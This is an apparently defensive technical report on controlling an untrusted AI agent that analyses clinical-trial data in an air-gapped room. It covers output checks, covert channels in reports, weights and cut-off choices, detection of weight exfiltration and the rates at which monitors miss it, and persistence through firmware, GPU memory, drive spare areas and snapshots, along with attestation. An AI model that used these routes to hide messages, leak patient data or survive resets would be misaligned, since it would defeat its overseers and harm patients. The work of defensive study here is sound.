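- Can the centre trust these researchers to use the data properly?
- Is the project an appropriate use of the data?
- Does the computing environment prevent unauthorised access?
- Has the centre removed names and other details that identify people?
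- Could the results reveal something about an individual?

Statistical disclosure control addresses the last question. One common rule sets a minimum number of people for every figure in a table. Suppose the minimum is ten, and the drug company's table shows that one patient at a small hospital had liver failure. Neighbours might work out who it was, so the checker blanks that cell. If the table still includes the total for all hospitals, a reader can recover the missing number by subtraction, so the checker has to recalculate the total or blank another figure.

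Results about a large group can also reveal private information. If all 40 patients at one hospital had the same side effect, anyone who knows that a particular person was treated there learns that the person had it, even though 40 is well above the minimum.

### Workload and errors

The best published workload figures come from OpenSAFELY, a health research platform run by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford. *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) reports that checkers received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and that the monthly number rose from fewer than ten to more than 40. Half of the requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. An answer could be a request for changes, which meant the researchers had to fix the problem and submit a new form (*The OpenSAFELY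 Output Checking Service*, Bennett Institute, 2023).

Reviewers also timed 75 of the reviews. About 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour. That is fast enough for tables, but a 5,000-word report from the drug company's agent would take about 20 minutes just to read once. An agent that exports every two days produces about 15 exports a month, so three such agents would match OpenSAFELY's monthly load in late 2022.

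Some centres do more checking. The Office for National Statistics, which supports more than 800 projects, has two people independently review every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. A second reviewer can catch what the first misses through tiredness or carelessness, but helps much less with problems that neither could have seen.

Figures on mistakes are much scarcer. The Bennett Institute reported how long its reviews took but not how many disclosures they missed. That number would be hard to measure without planting some disclosures.

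### The SACRO tools

*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes software meant to reduce the checkers' workload. Researchers replace their usual commands for making tables and fitting statistical models with versions that also run the disclosure checks. The software warns them immediately if, for example, a table includes a group that is too small. They can fix the problem, have the software blank the risky cells, or ask for an exception. The checkers then see all the outputs and warnings in one viewer and decide what to release.

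The software groups outputs by the risks they carry, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every kind of output. A pie chart, for example, goes through the same checks as a table of counts. Each centre sets its own thresholds.

Staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland tried the tools on files from past projects and found them as accurate as a human checker. The centre gave no figures, so the comparison doesn't show how many problems either of them missed. DARE UK also gives no detection rate in its account of SOAR, a 14-month trial of similar software at the Office for National Statistics.

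The tools help least with the exports that leave an agent the most freedom, such as text files and code. Researchers can add these to a submission, but SACRO treats them as unsupported outputs, so people have to check them. If the drug company used the software, it should run the checks again outside the agent's machine, because the agent could alter a warning produced on its own machine.

### Releasing trained models

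A trained model can reveal information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an outsider studies a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. If the model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

The GRAIMatter project developed recommendations for centres that want to release such models. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) covers steps to take before a project starts and while it is running. Smith, Albashir and colleagues later built on this work with a tool that runs several attacks on a model and gives staff a risk report. For models based on decision trees, they could predict with high accuracy which configurations were unnecessarily risky. The risk was only weakly correlated with the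 model's performance, so a centre can often insist on a safer configuration without losing much accuracy.

They had not yet extended this to more complex models. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking trained models as "very much a specialist activity", with many issues still unresolved. These attacks test for traces of patients, so none of them would find a message an agent had deliberately placed in the weights.

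### Where the comparison with an agent fails

Research centres mainly guard against accidents, because their researchers are trained and accredited and would put their careers at risk by smuggling data out. Their check on outputs can therefore be fairly light. An agent that nobody fully trusts fails the "safe people" part of the framework, and the company can't make up for that by applying the other four parts as written.

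The rules stop a table from exposing an individual patient, but the drug company's most valuable secret is a fact about thousands of patients. A table showing that 60% of the treated group improved would reveal that secret and still pass every test for small groups.

An agent can also follow all the rules and still leak information through the choices they leave open. If it may divide patients into five age bands by picking four cut-off ages from 60, it has 487,635 options. Its choice could carry up to about 19 bits, although the minimum group size would rule out some of the resulting tables. A checker who sees one sensible set of bands has no reason to ask why the agent didn't pick another. The company can remove this choice by setting the bands before the run.

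Guidance on dishonest staff is a closer match. *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is organised around preventing, monitoring and auditing. One of its preventive measures is to limit each person's access to sensitive data to what they need. For the drug company, this means keeping any records that the analysis doesn't need off the machine, so that the agent can't leak them.

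### One-way links and gateways

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, 2026 guidance for industrial systems that the NCSC produced with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others, recommends outward-only connections where possible. A mistake in the settings of ordinary network equipment can turn a one-way connection into a two-way one, which a diode's hardware prevents.

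If the company replaced its drive with a diode that only lets data out, nobody outside could use the link to send the agent instructions or malware, and no infected drive would come back into the room. But the diode wouldn't check or limit what the export contains. The NCSC likewise says that a diode only ensures the direction of data flow and doesn't provide the wider protections of a cross-domain gateway.

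A diode could make leaks worse. The machine would no longer have an air gap in the strict sense, because a wire would connect it to something outside. At one gigabit per second, the wire could carry a terabyte of model weights in about two and a quarter hours. The company would need to apply the same checks to the diode's output that it now applies to the drive, and also limit the volume of data.

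Australian gateway guidance, last updated in 2021, describes a common design for two-way transfers that uses a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with filtering servers around them. The 2026 guidance, to which the Australians contributed, warns against using two diodes if only software on the trusted side handles the incoming data. At a minimum, the NCSC wants hardware to verify the structure of untrusted data first, because an attacker might exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

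The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) also rejects the idea that a single box between two networks can eliminate risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC now thinks of a gateway as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves through them. The drug company's procedure is already a pipeline of this kind, but it can only build confidence in properties that somebody can check.

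### Fixed formats

The company can give the agent less choice over what it writes by replacing the report with a form. The UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* (2023), a set of tips from people who run research data centres, recommends asking researchers for a fixed format or template because it makes human and automated checks easier. A form also lowers the maximum amount of information an untrusted agent can hide in its output.

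A form with 20 boxes, each for a three-digit number, can carry at most 199 bits, compared with 240,000 for a 30-kilobyte report. The share of those 199 bits that carries hidden information should be much smaller still.

The drawback is that a form has no box for unexpected findings. If the agent notices that two hospitals seem to have swapped the drug and the placebo, the company badly needs to know, but it can't learn this from 20 numbers about side effects. Staff could read a full report inside the locked room, take out only the form, and then investigate the possible swap themselves. They will remember the main findings but not the exact wording, so most of a message hidden in the wording would stay in the room.

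### Rewriting and recomputing

Staff could also rewrite the report before release. A thorough rewrite can destroy information hidden in the phrasing, but the agent could still hide information in its choice of which findings to include or put first. The rewriter has to be independent of the agent, because a second copy of the same model might recognise a hidden pattern and preserve it.

Recomputing is better for numbers and code. A colleague reads the agent's analysis code, runs it on a clean machine with the original records, and releases only those results. This stops the agent from altering a number after calculating it, but the agent can still influence the number through its choice of method, unless staff fixed the method in advance.

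The same approach works for a trained model. Staff export the agent's training code instead of 100 megabytes of weights, review the code, and train the model again on a clean machine with random starting values they choose themselves, so the agent no longer sets each weight directly. The company has to pay for the training twice, and somebody has to understand what the code does because it can still influence the model.

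In a stricter version, the agent never sees the real records. It writes and tests its code on made-up patient records, and staff run the finished code on the real ones. The code can't contain the trial result, because the agent didn't know it. The agent could still write code that hides the result in its output when it runs, so the output needs a fixed format. This arrangement makes the agent much less useful, because it can't look at a strange result and decide what to try next.

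### A cap on total volume

A size cap is the easiest of these limits to enforce, because software can measure an export without interpreting its contents. At ten megabytes per export and one export every two days, about 1.8 gigabytes would leave the room each year. At that rate, exporting a one-terabyte model would take 548 years, and a 100-gigabyte model 55 years. The cap has to cover all exports together, including any that staff make for convenience between scheduled ones.

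Limiting how much data is released protects model weights well and hinders the research little, unless the research product is itself a large model. It protects the patient records much less, because they would easily fit into a single export, and it does nothing to keep secret whether the drug worked.

### Verifying output to protect model weights

Companies that serve a language model to the public can't set such a tight cap, because they have to send large amounts of text to customers every day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the text by recomputing it. A model writes in short units called tokens and picks among the likely ones using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A trusted machine runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, then compares its tokens with those the server sent. If an attacker who controls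 the server has swapped tokens to encode pieces of the weights, some of the tokens won't match.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 1%, while its introduction gives 0.01%. False alarms on a busy server would be manageable at 0.01%, but a rate of 1% would produce a hundred times as many.

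Honest servers also produce mismatches, because small rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of normal responses. They then turned the earlier method's classifier into an alarm that went off at the first token it rated dangerous, a rule the original paper had not specified. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed, this alarm missed every attack and went off on all the normal traffic.

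Their own monitor gathers evidence over many responses. It starts with a score of one and multiplies it after each response, by more than one if the mismatches are more suspicious than usual and by less than one if they aren't. The alarm goes off at 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set it up. The monitor caught every attack by an attacker without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses.

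An attacker who knew the seed could do better by changing tokens only where the top candidates were nearly tied, since honest mismatches are common there. The monitor caught all such attacks at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but none at 0.030 bits per token within 250 responses on another. Normal responses from the second model averaged about 280 tokens, so roughly 2,100 bits could have leaked unnoticed, enough for eight encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that limiting leaks to rates like these may slow theft enough to protect weights but doesn't protect small secrets.

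Output verification also addresses a different problem from the drug company's. It is meant to detect tampering with the server, and it assumes that the model is behaving as intended. If the agent itself chooses one word over another because the drug failed, the trusted copy will choose the same word, and the two outputs will match.

### What the company gives up

A stricter format lowers the limit on leaks, but it also removes information that the company may want:

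| What leaves the room | Upper limit per export | Exports needed to carry all patient records | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-megabyte dataset | 80 million bits | 1 | Nothing |
| 30-kilobyte report | 240,000 bits | 167 | Data for later analyses |
| Form with 20 three-digit numbers | 199 bits | About 200,000 | Explanations and unexpected findings |
| One of 16 verdicts | 4 bits | 10 million | The size of each effect |
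| Yes or no | 1 bit | 40 million | Everything except one answer |

Releasing the form instead of the full report is probably the best tradeoff. It cuts the upper limit by a factor of 1,200, and staff can recover much of the lost detail by reading the full report in the room. Releasing a single verdict instead of the form cuts the limit by only another factor of 50, and the company loses the numbers it needs to choose a dose or satisfy a regulator.

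The most extreme limit on output is the low-bandwidth oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) as a way to get useful answers from an AI that might try to manipulate its readers. The AI may only choose its answer from a short list, which limits how much other information it can convey. An answer chosen from eight possible doses, for example, carries at most three bits. This method requires people to know the possible answers in advance, and much of research consists of finding them.

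Since even a one-bit answer can reveal whether the drug worked, the company must also control who receives the exports, and when. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, a set of principles from Britain's national institute for health data research, advises centres to assume that anything they release could eventually become public. The company can plan for this by letting only a few people see any export before it announces the result. After the announcement, the result no longer needs to be kept secret, but the patient records still do.

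## What a reset erases and what it leaves

The checks at the release point control what information leaves the room, while the depth of the reset determines what can carry over from one run to a later one. A reset can be as limited as starting a new conversation or as thorough as replacing the computer.

| Reset | What it clears | What remains | Access needed to use what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
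| New model context | The text the model was working from | Files, running programs and everything else on the machine | An ordinary shell |
| New container | Files and programs inside the container | Folders shared with the host computer; data in some graphics processors | Ordinary access to the folder; permission to run programs on the graphics processor |
| Restored virtual-machine snapshot | All changes to the virtual machine since the snapshot | Anything the snapshot already contained; shared folders; the host computer | Ordinary access to the first two; an escape from the virtual machine to reach the host |
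| Re-imaged disk | Every part of the disk that the image overwrites | Parts it doesn't overwrite; the drive's hidden spare area; other disks; memory; firmware | Administrator rights for unused parts of the disk; usually laboratory equipment for the spare area |
| Full power-off | Main memory, usually within a minute | Disks, firmware and saved hardware settings | Ordinary access to the disks |
| Rewritten firmware | The firmware that staff rewrite | Firmware in other components; disks | Control of the component, through administrator rights or a flaw |
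| Replaced hardware | Everything in the parts that staff remove | Parts they keep; copies outside the machine | Whatever access the new run has to them |

The table lists the resets roughly from shallow to deep, but a deeper reset doesn't automatically include the shallower ones. Turning the machine off for an hour empties its memory but leaves every file on the disk. The drug company's nightly wipe combines three of the resets: the power-off, the new disk image and the new context.

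The last column matters because data that only a laboratory can recover won't help Wednesday's run, though it might help someone who steals the machine.

### Contexts, containers and graphics memory

If staff clear only the context, the agent can still list the files in its working folder on its next run and read any notes there. This requires no special skill or permissions.

Replacing the container erases the agent's notes if they were stored inside it. But operators often connect a folder on the host computer so that they don't have to copy large datasets into every new container, and that folder remains each time the container is replaced.

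Graphics processors have their own memory, which starting a new container doesn't necessarily clear. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that on some processors one program could read what another had left in a small, fast store called local memory, even when the programs belonged to different users or ran in separate Docker containers. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a program could recover the store's full 5.5 megabytes or so each time the processor ran one step of a language model's calculation, or 181 megabytes over a whole query. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with only a few wrong or missing words.

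The drug company's 5,000 patient records come to about 5 megabytes, so they would fit. However, Sorensen and Khlaaf eavesdropped on a program that was still running and did not test whether data outlasts a reset. A new run could find Monday's data only if nothing else had used that part of the processor in between.

They tested devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on those from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google later found it on some Imagination processors. Nvidia, whose processors dominate AI work, confirmed that its devices were not affected, possibly because earlier researchers had found similar leaks in Nvidia devices. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and AMD was still considering what to do.

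The fix is for the processor to clear local memory after each program finishes and before another can start. One AMD driver already cleared it, but in a separate step, so another program could run before the memory was cleared.

### What a snapshot brings back

A full snapshot copies a virtual machine's disk and active memory, so the machine resumes in the exact state that was saved. A volume snapshot copies only the disk, so the machine has to start up again from it. Restoring either kind undoes every later change to the machine, including any that nobody noticed.

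Restoring a snapshot also brings back everything that was there when it was taken. Suppose staff install software, let the agent do a short trial run to test the setup, and then take the snapshot. Restoring it each night will bring back any note the agent wrote during the trial. The company should take the snapshot before the agent first runs, and store it where the agent can't change it. The same goes for the disk image used in its nightly wipe.

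### Main memory after the power goes off

Each cell of a computer's main memory is a tiny capacitor that leaks charge, so the machine has to recharge it many times a second. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested the common assumption that the contents vanish as soon as the power goes off. In six computers made between 1999 and 2007, they filled parts of the memory with a random pattern, stopped recharging it for a measured time, and counted the wrong bits. An error rate of 50% meant that nothing was left, since guessing would also get half the bits wrong.

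At normal operating temperatures, the machine whose memory faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. But at about −50 °C, all four machines tested still had at least 99.9% of their bits correct after a minute without power. A memory module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour lost only 0.17% of its data. Even when a tenth of the bits were wrong, the researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit encryption key of a common type within seconds.

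Newer memory generally loses data faster when the power is cut. The firmware developer 3mdeb tested two recent generations, DDR4 and DDR5, in laptops and desktop computers. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that at room temperature, useful data is unlikely to survive 10 seconds without power in most modules, though some keep it longer. In *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), 3mdeb's testers disconnected laptop batteries and pulled out power cords to time the power cuts better, but suspected that their timing still wasn't precise enough.

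That advice applies to memory without error correction, but servers usually have error-correcting memory. Halderman and colleagues found that many computers built for error-correcting memory wiped it at every startup, with no way to turn this off. On the other computers, starting up overwrote only a few megabytes.

At room temperature, unplugging the drug company's machine for a few minutes is therefore more than enough to clear its memory. A restart without a power cut doesn't clear it in this way, because the memory keeps its charge throughout. The next run would still need more access than an ordinary account has to look for old data there, since operating systems blank memory before giving it to a new program.

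Shutting down must also cut power to every part of the machine. *SRAM Has No Chill* (2025) describes a physical attack on the chips in embedded systems, where different parts have separate power supplies. Someone holding the device can exploit that separation to recover secrets from memory inside the chip. In a server, pressing the power button usually leaves the management controller running, so the technician should unplug the server.

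### Flash drives

A flash drive can erase data only in large blocks. When a program changes a file, the drive writes the new version somewhere else and updates an internal map, whereas a conventional hard disk can overwrite the file in place. The old version stays in the flash chips until the drive erases the block that holds it. Flash drives also contain more storage than their advertised capacity, which gives them room to do this.

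Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested how much data remains on solid-state drives after erasure (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, 2011). They wrote recognisable patterns to drives, erased the data in various ways, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. The drives had 6% to 25% more physical storage than their stated capacity. On one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of the same file.

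They then tested the erase command built into drives. Of 12 drives, eight reported that they supported it. One of those encrypted its data, so nobody could tell whether the erasure had worked. Among the remaining seven:

- Four erased everything reliably.
- Two erased properly only under certain conditions, but correctly reported when they had failed.
- One reported success with all of its data intact, and a computer could still open the files as usual.

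Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data, or 1%, after 20 passes. Overwriting individual files worked much worse. Each published method tested left, at worst, between 4% and 75% of the file on ordinary solid-state drives. Deleting files and then overwriting the free space 100 times left 79% or more on the one such drive tested.

Software couldn't read most of these leftovers, except on the drive that kept everything. Wei and colleagues built a $1,000 device that could read them and estimated that a simpler one would cost $200, so a burglar could afford one. The agent can't take its own drive apart, so leftovers in the spare area are a greater risk to the patients' privacy than to the reset.

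Unerased disk space is a more mundane problem, but it probably matters more for persistence. If the company's disk image fills 200 gigabytes of a two-terabyte drive and the copying software writes only those 200, the other 1.8 terabytes still hold whatever the previous run wrote there. A later run with administrator rights could read it with ordinary tools. Staff should overwrite or erase the whole drive before they copy the image, then read back parts that should be blank.

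These tests are 15 years old, and current drives may carry out the erase command more reliably. But the tests showed that a drive can report a successful erasure when the erasure failed, so there is reason to test each model before relying on its erase command.

### The current rules on erasing media

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current US guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it on 26 September 2025 to replace the 2014 version. It is written for federal agencies, and other organisations can follow it voluntarily.

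In the public draft from July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard define three methods. *Clearing* a device removes data from every location a user can address, which protects against anyone who reads the device in the normal way. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even in a state-of-the-art laboratory, but leaves the device potentially usable. *Destroying* it makes both recovery and reuse impossible. By these definitions, the drug company's nightly disk image at best clears the device, and only if it covers the whole disk.

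The draft warns that an overwrite can miss hidden areas. In its example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but the user can reach only 900. User data may be anywhere on the drive, so an overwrite could miss 124 gigabytes, enough to hold a 100-gigabyte model. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, in some cases up to 39, because this adds very little protection. Organisations that need more than a clear should purge or destroy the device.

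The draft covers firmware less directly. It notes that one computer can contain several kinds of storage, including the disk, the motherboard and memory, and that each may need different treatment. It advises buyers to ask manufacturers which areas an erase command skips. In its sample statement for an imaginary hard drive, the drive keeps its device logs after an erasure.

According to NIST's announcement, the final version covers how far to trust a manufacturer's erase commands but leaves most technical detail to other documents. For that detail, organisations should follow the IEEE 2883 standard, specifications from the US National Security Agency, or another standard they have approved.

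The guidance is meant to protect confidentiality by stopping people from recovering data, so a drive can meet that aim while running altered firmware that contains no patient data. The drug company also needs to check that the machine is running the software it should be.

The guidance does explain one method in detail, cryptographic erasure. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and staff erase the data by destroying the key. Changing 256 bits then makes terabytes unreadable in a fraction of a second, including anything in the spare area. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft requires that encryption was on before any sensitive data arrived and that every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups. Wei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers who had made mistakes in ordinary erase commands would always destroy keys properly. Outsiders can't easily check whether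 a key has been destroyed.

For the drug company, using a new key for every run as well as overwriting the disk is still little extra work. If the machine keeps the key only in main memory, the power cut destroys it too.

### Firmware implants

A computer runs firmware from a chip on its motherboard before it loads anything from the disk. Attackers who alter that firmware can restore their software even after someone completely wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system.

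Spies have hidden implants in the flash chip that stores a motherboard's firmware. In 2018 ESET described LoJax, the first such implant that researchers had caught in a real attack. It came from Sednit, a group that the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence, and it survived both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard disk. In January 2022 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported another, MoonBounce, which it linked to the Chinese-speaking group APT41. MoonBounce's later stages ran only in memory, so it left no trace on the disk. To remove such an implant, the owner has to rewrite the motherboard's firmware or replace the board.

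Few cases are known, but as with malware that crosses air gaps, others may have gone undetected, since an implant that leaves nothing on the disk is hard to find. The known cases show that a skilled attacker who already controls a machine can hide an implant in its firmware.

Like those groups, an AI agent would need high privileges, a way past any write protection or signature check, and detailed knowledge of the particular board. A mistake could leave the machine unable to start, which staff would notice. There is no public record of an AI agent hiding information in firmware to get past a reset. Of these obstacles, privileges are the easiest for the company to control, because it can give the agent an ordinary user account.

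### Management controllers and rented servers

Although small, the management controller is an important target because it can restart the server remotely, access the server's files, memory, screen and keyboard, and replace the server's firmware. It also has its own firmware and logs, which remain after the main disk is wiped.

The security company Eclypsium tested how well a cloud provider reset this component between customers. It rented a physical server from IBM's SoftLayer service, changed one bit in a comment in the controller's firmware as a harmless marker, added an administrator account to the controller, and returned the server. Eclypsium then rented more servers until it got the same machine back, which it recognised by the serial number.

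IBM's cleaning process removed the extra account but left the altered firmware. It also left the controller's logs and main password unchanged, so a new customer could have learned something about what the previous one did. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne and published it in February 2019.

Eclypsium had reported the problem to IBM in September 2018 and had seen no fix by 16 February 2019. IBM announced changes the day before publication and rated the issue as low severity. Eclypsium disagreed and scored it 9.3 out of 10, because whoever controls this component controls the server. The test covered one server at one provider, so it can't show how common the failure was, but it does show that a reset can remove a visible change, in this case an extra account, and miss a deeper one.

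The case is relevant to any company that runs its agent on a rented machine. It also qualifies the last row of the table, because replacement hardware may have been used before. Eclypsium points out that a rented server could pass through dozens of customers, each with direct control of it.

Eclypsium explains that software running on a server can send commands to the controller without logging in. That leaves the controller's check of the firmware's digital signature to block altered firmware, but some controllers lacked this check or had flaws in it.

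Recent findings suggest that this firmware layer is still weak, including in servers used for AI. In March 2025 the firmware company AMI fixed a flaw in MegaRAC, the software that runs the controllers in many manufacturers' servers. The flaw let an attacker skip the login, either over the network or from the server itself. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In September 2025 the security company Binarly reported two flaws in controllers from Supermicro, a large supplier of AI servers. Both let altered firmware pass the signature check, and one bypassed a fix that Supermicro had issued earlier that year.

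Unplugging the controller's network cable keeps outsiders from reaching it, but software on the server still can. The company can update the controller's firmware before the first run and, where the hardware allows it, switch off the connection between the server and the controller. It could also avoid the problem by choosing a workstation without one.

### Repeated random numbers

Restoring a full snapshot can itself do harm, because the machine may repeat "random" numbers it has already produced. Computers make unpredictable numbers by collecting small irregularities, such as the timing of mouse movements and network traffic, and storing them in memory. A full snapshot copies that store, and each restore brings back the same copy.

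Ristenpart and Yilek, in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), showed that restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can make a web browser reuse secrets. They restored a machine, had its browser open a secure connection to one server, then restored the same snapshot and connected to a second server. The browser should generate a new secret for each connection, but in three of six combinations of browser and operating system, it sent both servers the same secret in every trial, so either server could have decrypted the other's traffic. One of those three failed only if the browser had visited a secure site before the snapshot. With Firefox, moving the mouse by 100 pixels after the restoration prevented the repeat.

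They also recovered the secret signing key of a web server that had run twice from one snapshot. An attacker with that key could impersonate the server. A follow-up, *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014), found cases in which Linux's own random number generator produced the same bits after every restoration. Linux can now detect a restored snapshot and refresh its store of randomness, but only if the virtual-machine software signals the restoration.

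The drug company could suffer from this without any attacker. Suppose it adds a random number r to each patient count in a published table, to hide the exact figure. Tuesday's table shows x₁ + r and Thursday's shows x₂ + r. If the restored machine used the same r both times, anyone can subtract one from the other:

(x₂ + r) − (x₁ + r) = x₂ − x₁

The noise cancels, and the reader learns exactly how many patients the company added in between. Reusing a snapshot can also distort the research. If the company runs a simulation ten times from the same snapshot to see how much the answer varies, it may get the same answer every time and wrongly conclude that the result is stable.

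Repeated random numbers could even undo a cryptographic erasure. If staff restore a virtual machine and it immediately generates a new disk key, that key could match Monday's, making any remaining encrypted data from Monday readable again.

The direct solution is to give the machine fresh random numbers from outside after each restoration, before any program needs them. As a backup, Ristenpart and Yilek proposed hedging, which mixes each random value with the message and the key so that a repeated value does less damage when the message is different. They added it to a widely used encryption library with little loss of speed. Hedging protects encryption and signatures, but it wouldn't make the repeated simulations independent. Starting the machine afresh from a disk image avoids the failures they found, though they did not test volume snapshots.

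### A wipe also destroys evidence

If Monday's run did something it shouldn't have, the nightly wipe erases the transcript, files and machine memory that hold the evidence. Anthropic found the January incident in its cybersecurity tests about seven months later because it still had the transcripts. With a nightly wipe and no other copy, it would have had no transcripts to search.

In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organisations to consult the people responsible for record-keeping before erasing anything. The drug company has a stronger reason than most to do this, because regulators may ask how it reached its results.

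The company therefore needs a second device that records what the agent does as it happens, in a form the agent can't alter or delete. A one-way link from the machine to a recorder in the same locked room would do this without connecting either to an outside network. Staff could also copy the disk after each run before wiping it. These records hold patient data and perhaps hidden messages, so they need the same protection as the machine. Staff must also keep them out of later runs, because an agent that can read the log of an earlier run can use it as memory.

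### What the nightly wipe leaves out

Done carefully, the drug company's wipe deals with the context, the containers, the main memory and the ordinary contents of the disk. A wipe of this kind usually omits:

- parts of the disk beyond the end of the image, and any second disk
- the drive's hidden spare area
- firmware on the motherboard and in the drives, graphics processors and network cards
- the management controller, with its settings and logs
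- the stored image itself, if the agent can write to it

The company can fix the first and last of these in an afternoon, and should do so before anything else because a later run could use them most easily. To protect the spare area, it should encrypt the disk and lock the room. Firmware is the hardest to handle. Rewriting all of it every night would take time and risk breaking the machine, and the old firmware may control the process that replaces it. The company could instead rewrite it less often, block changes in between, and use measured boot and attestation to verify that nothing has changed.

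Even if staff replaced the whole machine every night, the agent could still retain information if they loaded Monday's analysis code onto the new machine on Wednesday.

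## How trusted computing shows that a machine is back in a known state

After the drug company's technician wipes the machine, it looks the same whether or not its firmware has been altered. Querying the machine can't reliably reveal a change, because altered firmware can return the same answers as the original. Trusted computing is the branch of computer security that deals with this problem. It records what the machine loads as it starts, using a small piece of hardware that ordinary software can't rewrite.

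### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard loads a small program called the boot loader, and the boot loader loads the operating system's kernel, which starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, usually 256 bits long, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The stage sends this hash, called a measurement, to a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

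The chip doesn't keep each measurement separately. It combines them in a platform configuration register (PCR), using the formula

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means that the two values are joined end to end. This operation is called extending the register. Apart from a reset, it is the only way to change a PCR, as 3mdeb (2020) explains.

A toy version with single digits shows the effect. Suppose H multiplies the old value by three, adds the measurement and keeps only the last digit:

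| Stage measured | Original measurement | PCR | Measurement with altered boot loader | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | — | 0 | — | 0 |
| Firmware | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boot loader | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Kernel | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the final value is 6 instead of 7 because it depends on every earlier measurement. The firmware measured the altered boot loader before it ran, so the boot loader can't keep its own measurement out of the register. It could send the chip a false measurement for the kernel, and in the toy version a 5 would bring the register back to 7. With a real 256-bit hash, finding a measurement that works would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, so software can't remove a measurement once the chip has recorded it. Arthur and Challener attribute this property to the one-way hash in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

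The weak point is the first code to run, because no earlier stage measures it. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for these chips, defines a root of trust as a component that must behave correctly "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". An implant in that first code could send the chip the hash of the original firmware, and every later value would look right.

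### Attestation

Altered software could also lie about what the PCR contains, so somebody outside the machine needs a signed copy. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe how to get one from routers and similar equipment. The drug company could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Before the agent's first run, staff start the clean machine and save its measurements as reference values.
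2. On Wednesday evening, the technician connects a small second computer, the verifier, which sends the machine a new random number.
3. The TPM signs that number and its PCR values with a key that never leaves the chip. The machine also supplies a log of the individual measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the PCR values from the log, and confirms that they match the signed ones.
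5. It then compares each measurement in the log with the reference values.

The random number stops the machine from replaying an earlier signed answer, and the key identifies the machine. Fedorkow and colleagues consider signed measurements of little value without proof of which device produced them. A wrong final value shows only that something changed, and the log helps identify what. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* includes a sample log of 136 measurements from one Ubuntu computer, and a routine software update can change several of them.

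The company should load the patient records only after the check succeeds. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives a similar example, in which a healthcare system sends electronic records only to a machine known to be in a good state. The verifier should stay in the locked room, or it becomes another device that crosses the air gap every cycle.

Reference values that the company recorded itself can show only that nothing has changed since then. They would not reveal an implant that was already there when the machine arrived. Signed values from the manufacturer can help detect such an implant, at least in the firmware.

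### Sealed storage

A TPM can also withhold a secret until its PCRs hold particular values, which is called sealing. If the company encrypts the patient records and seals the key to the clean values, a machine with an altered boot loader can't read them. This works even if the technician forgets to run the verifier. But a legitimate update also changes the values, so staff have to reseal the key each time and keep a backup elsewhere.

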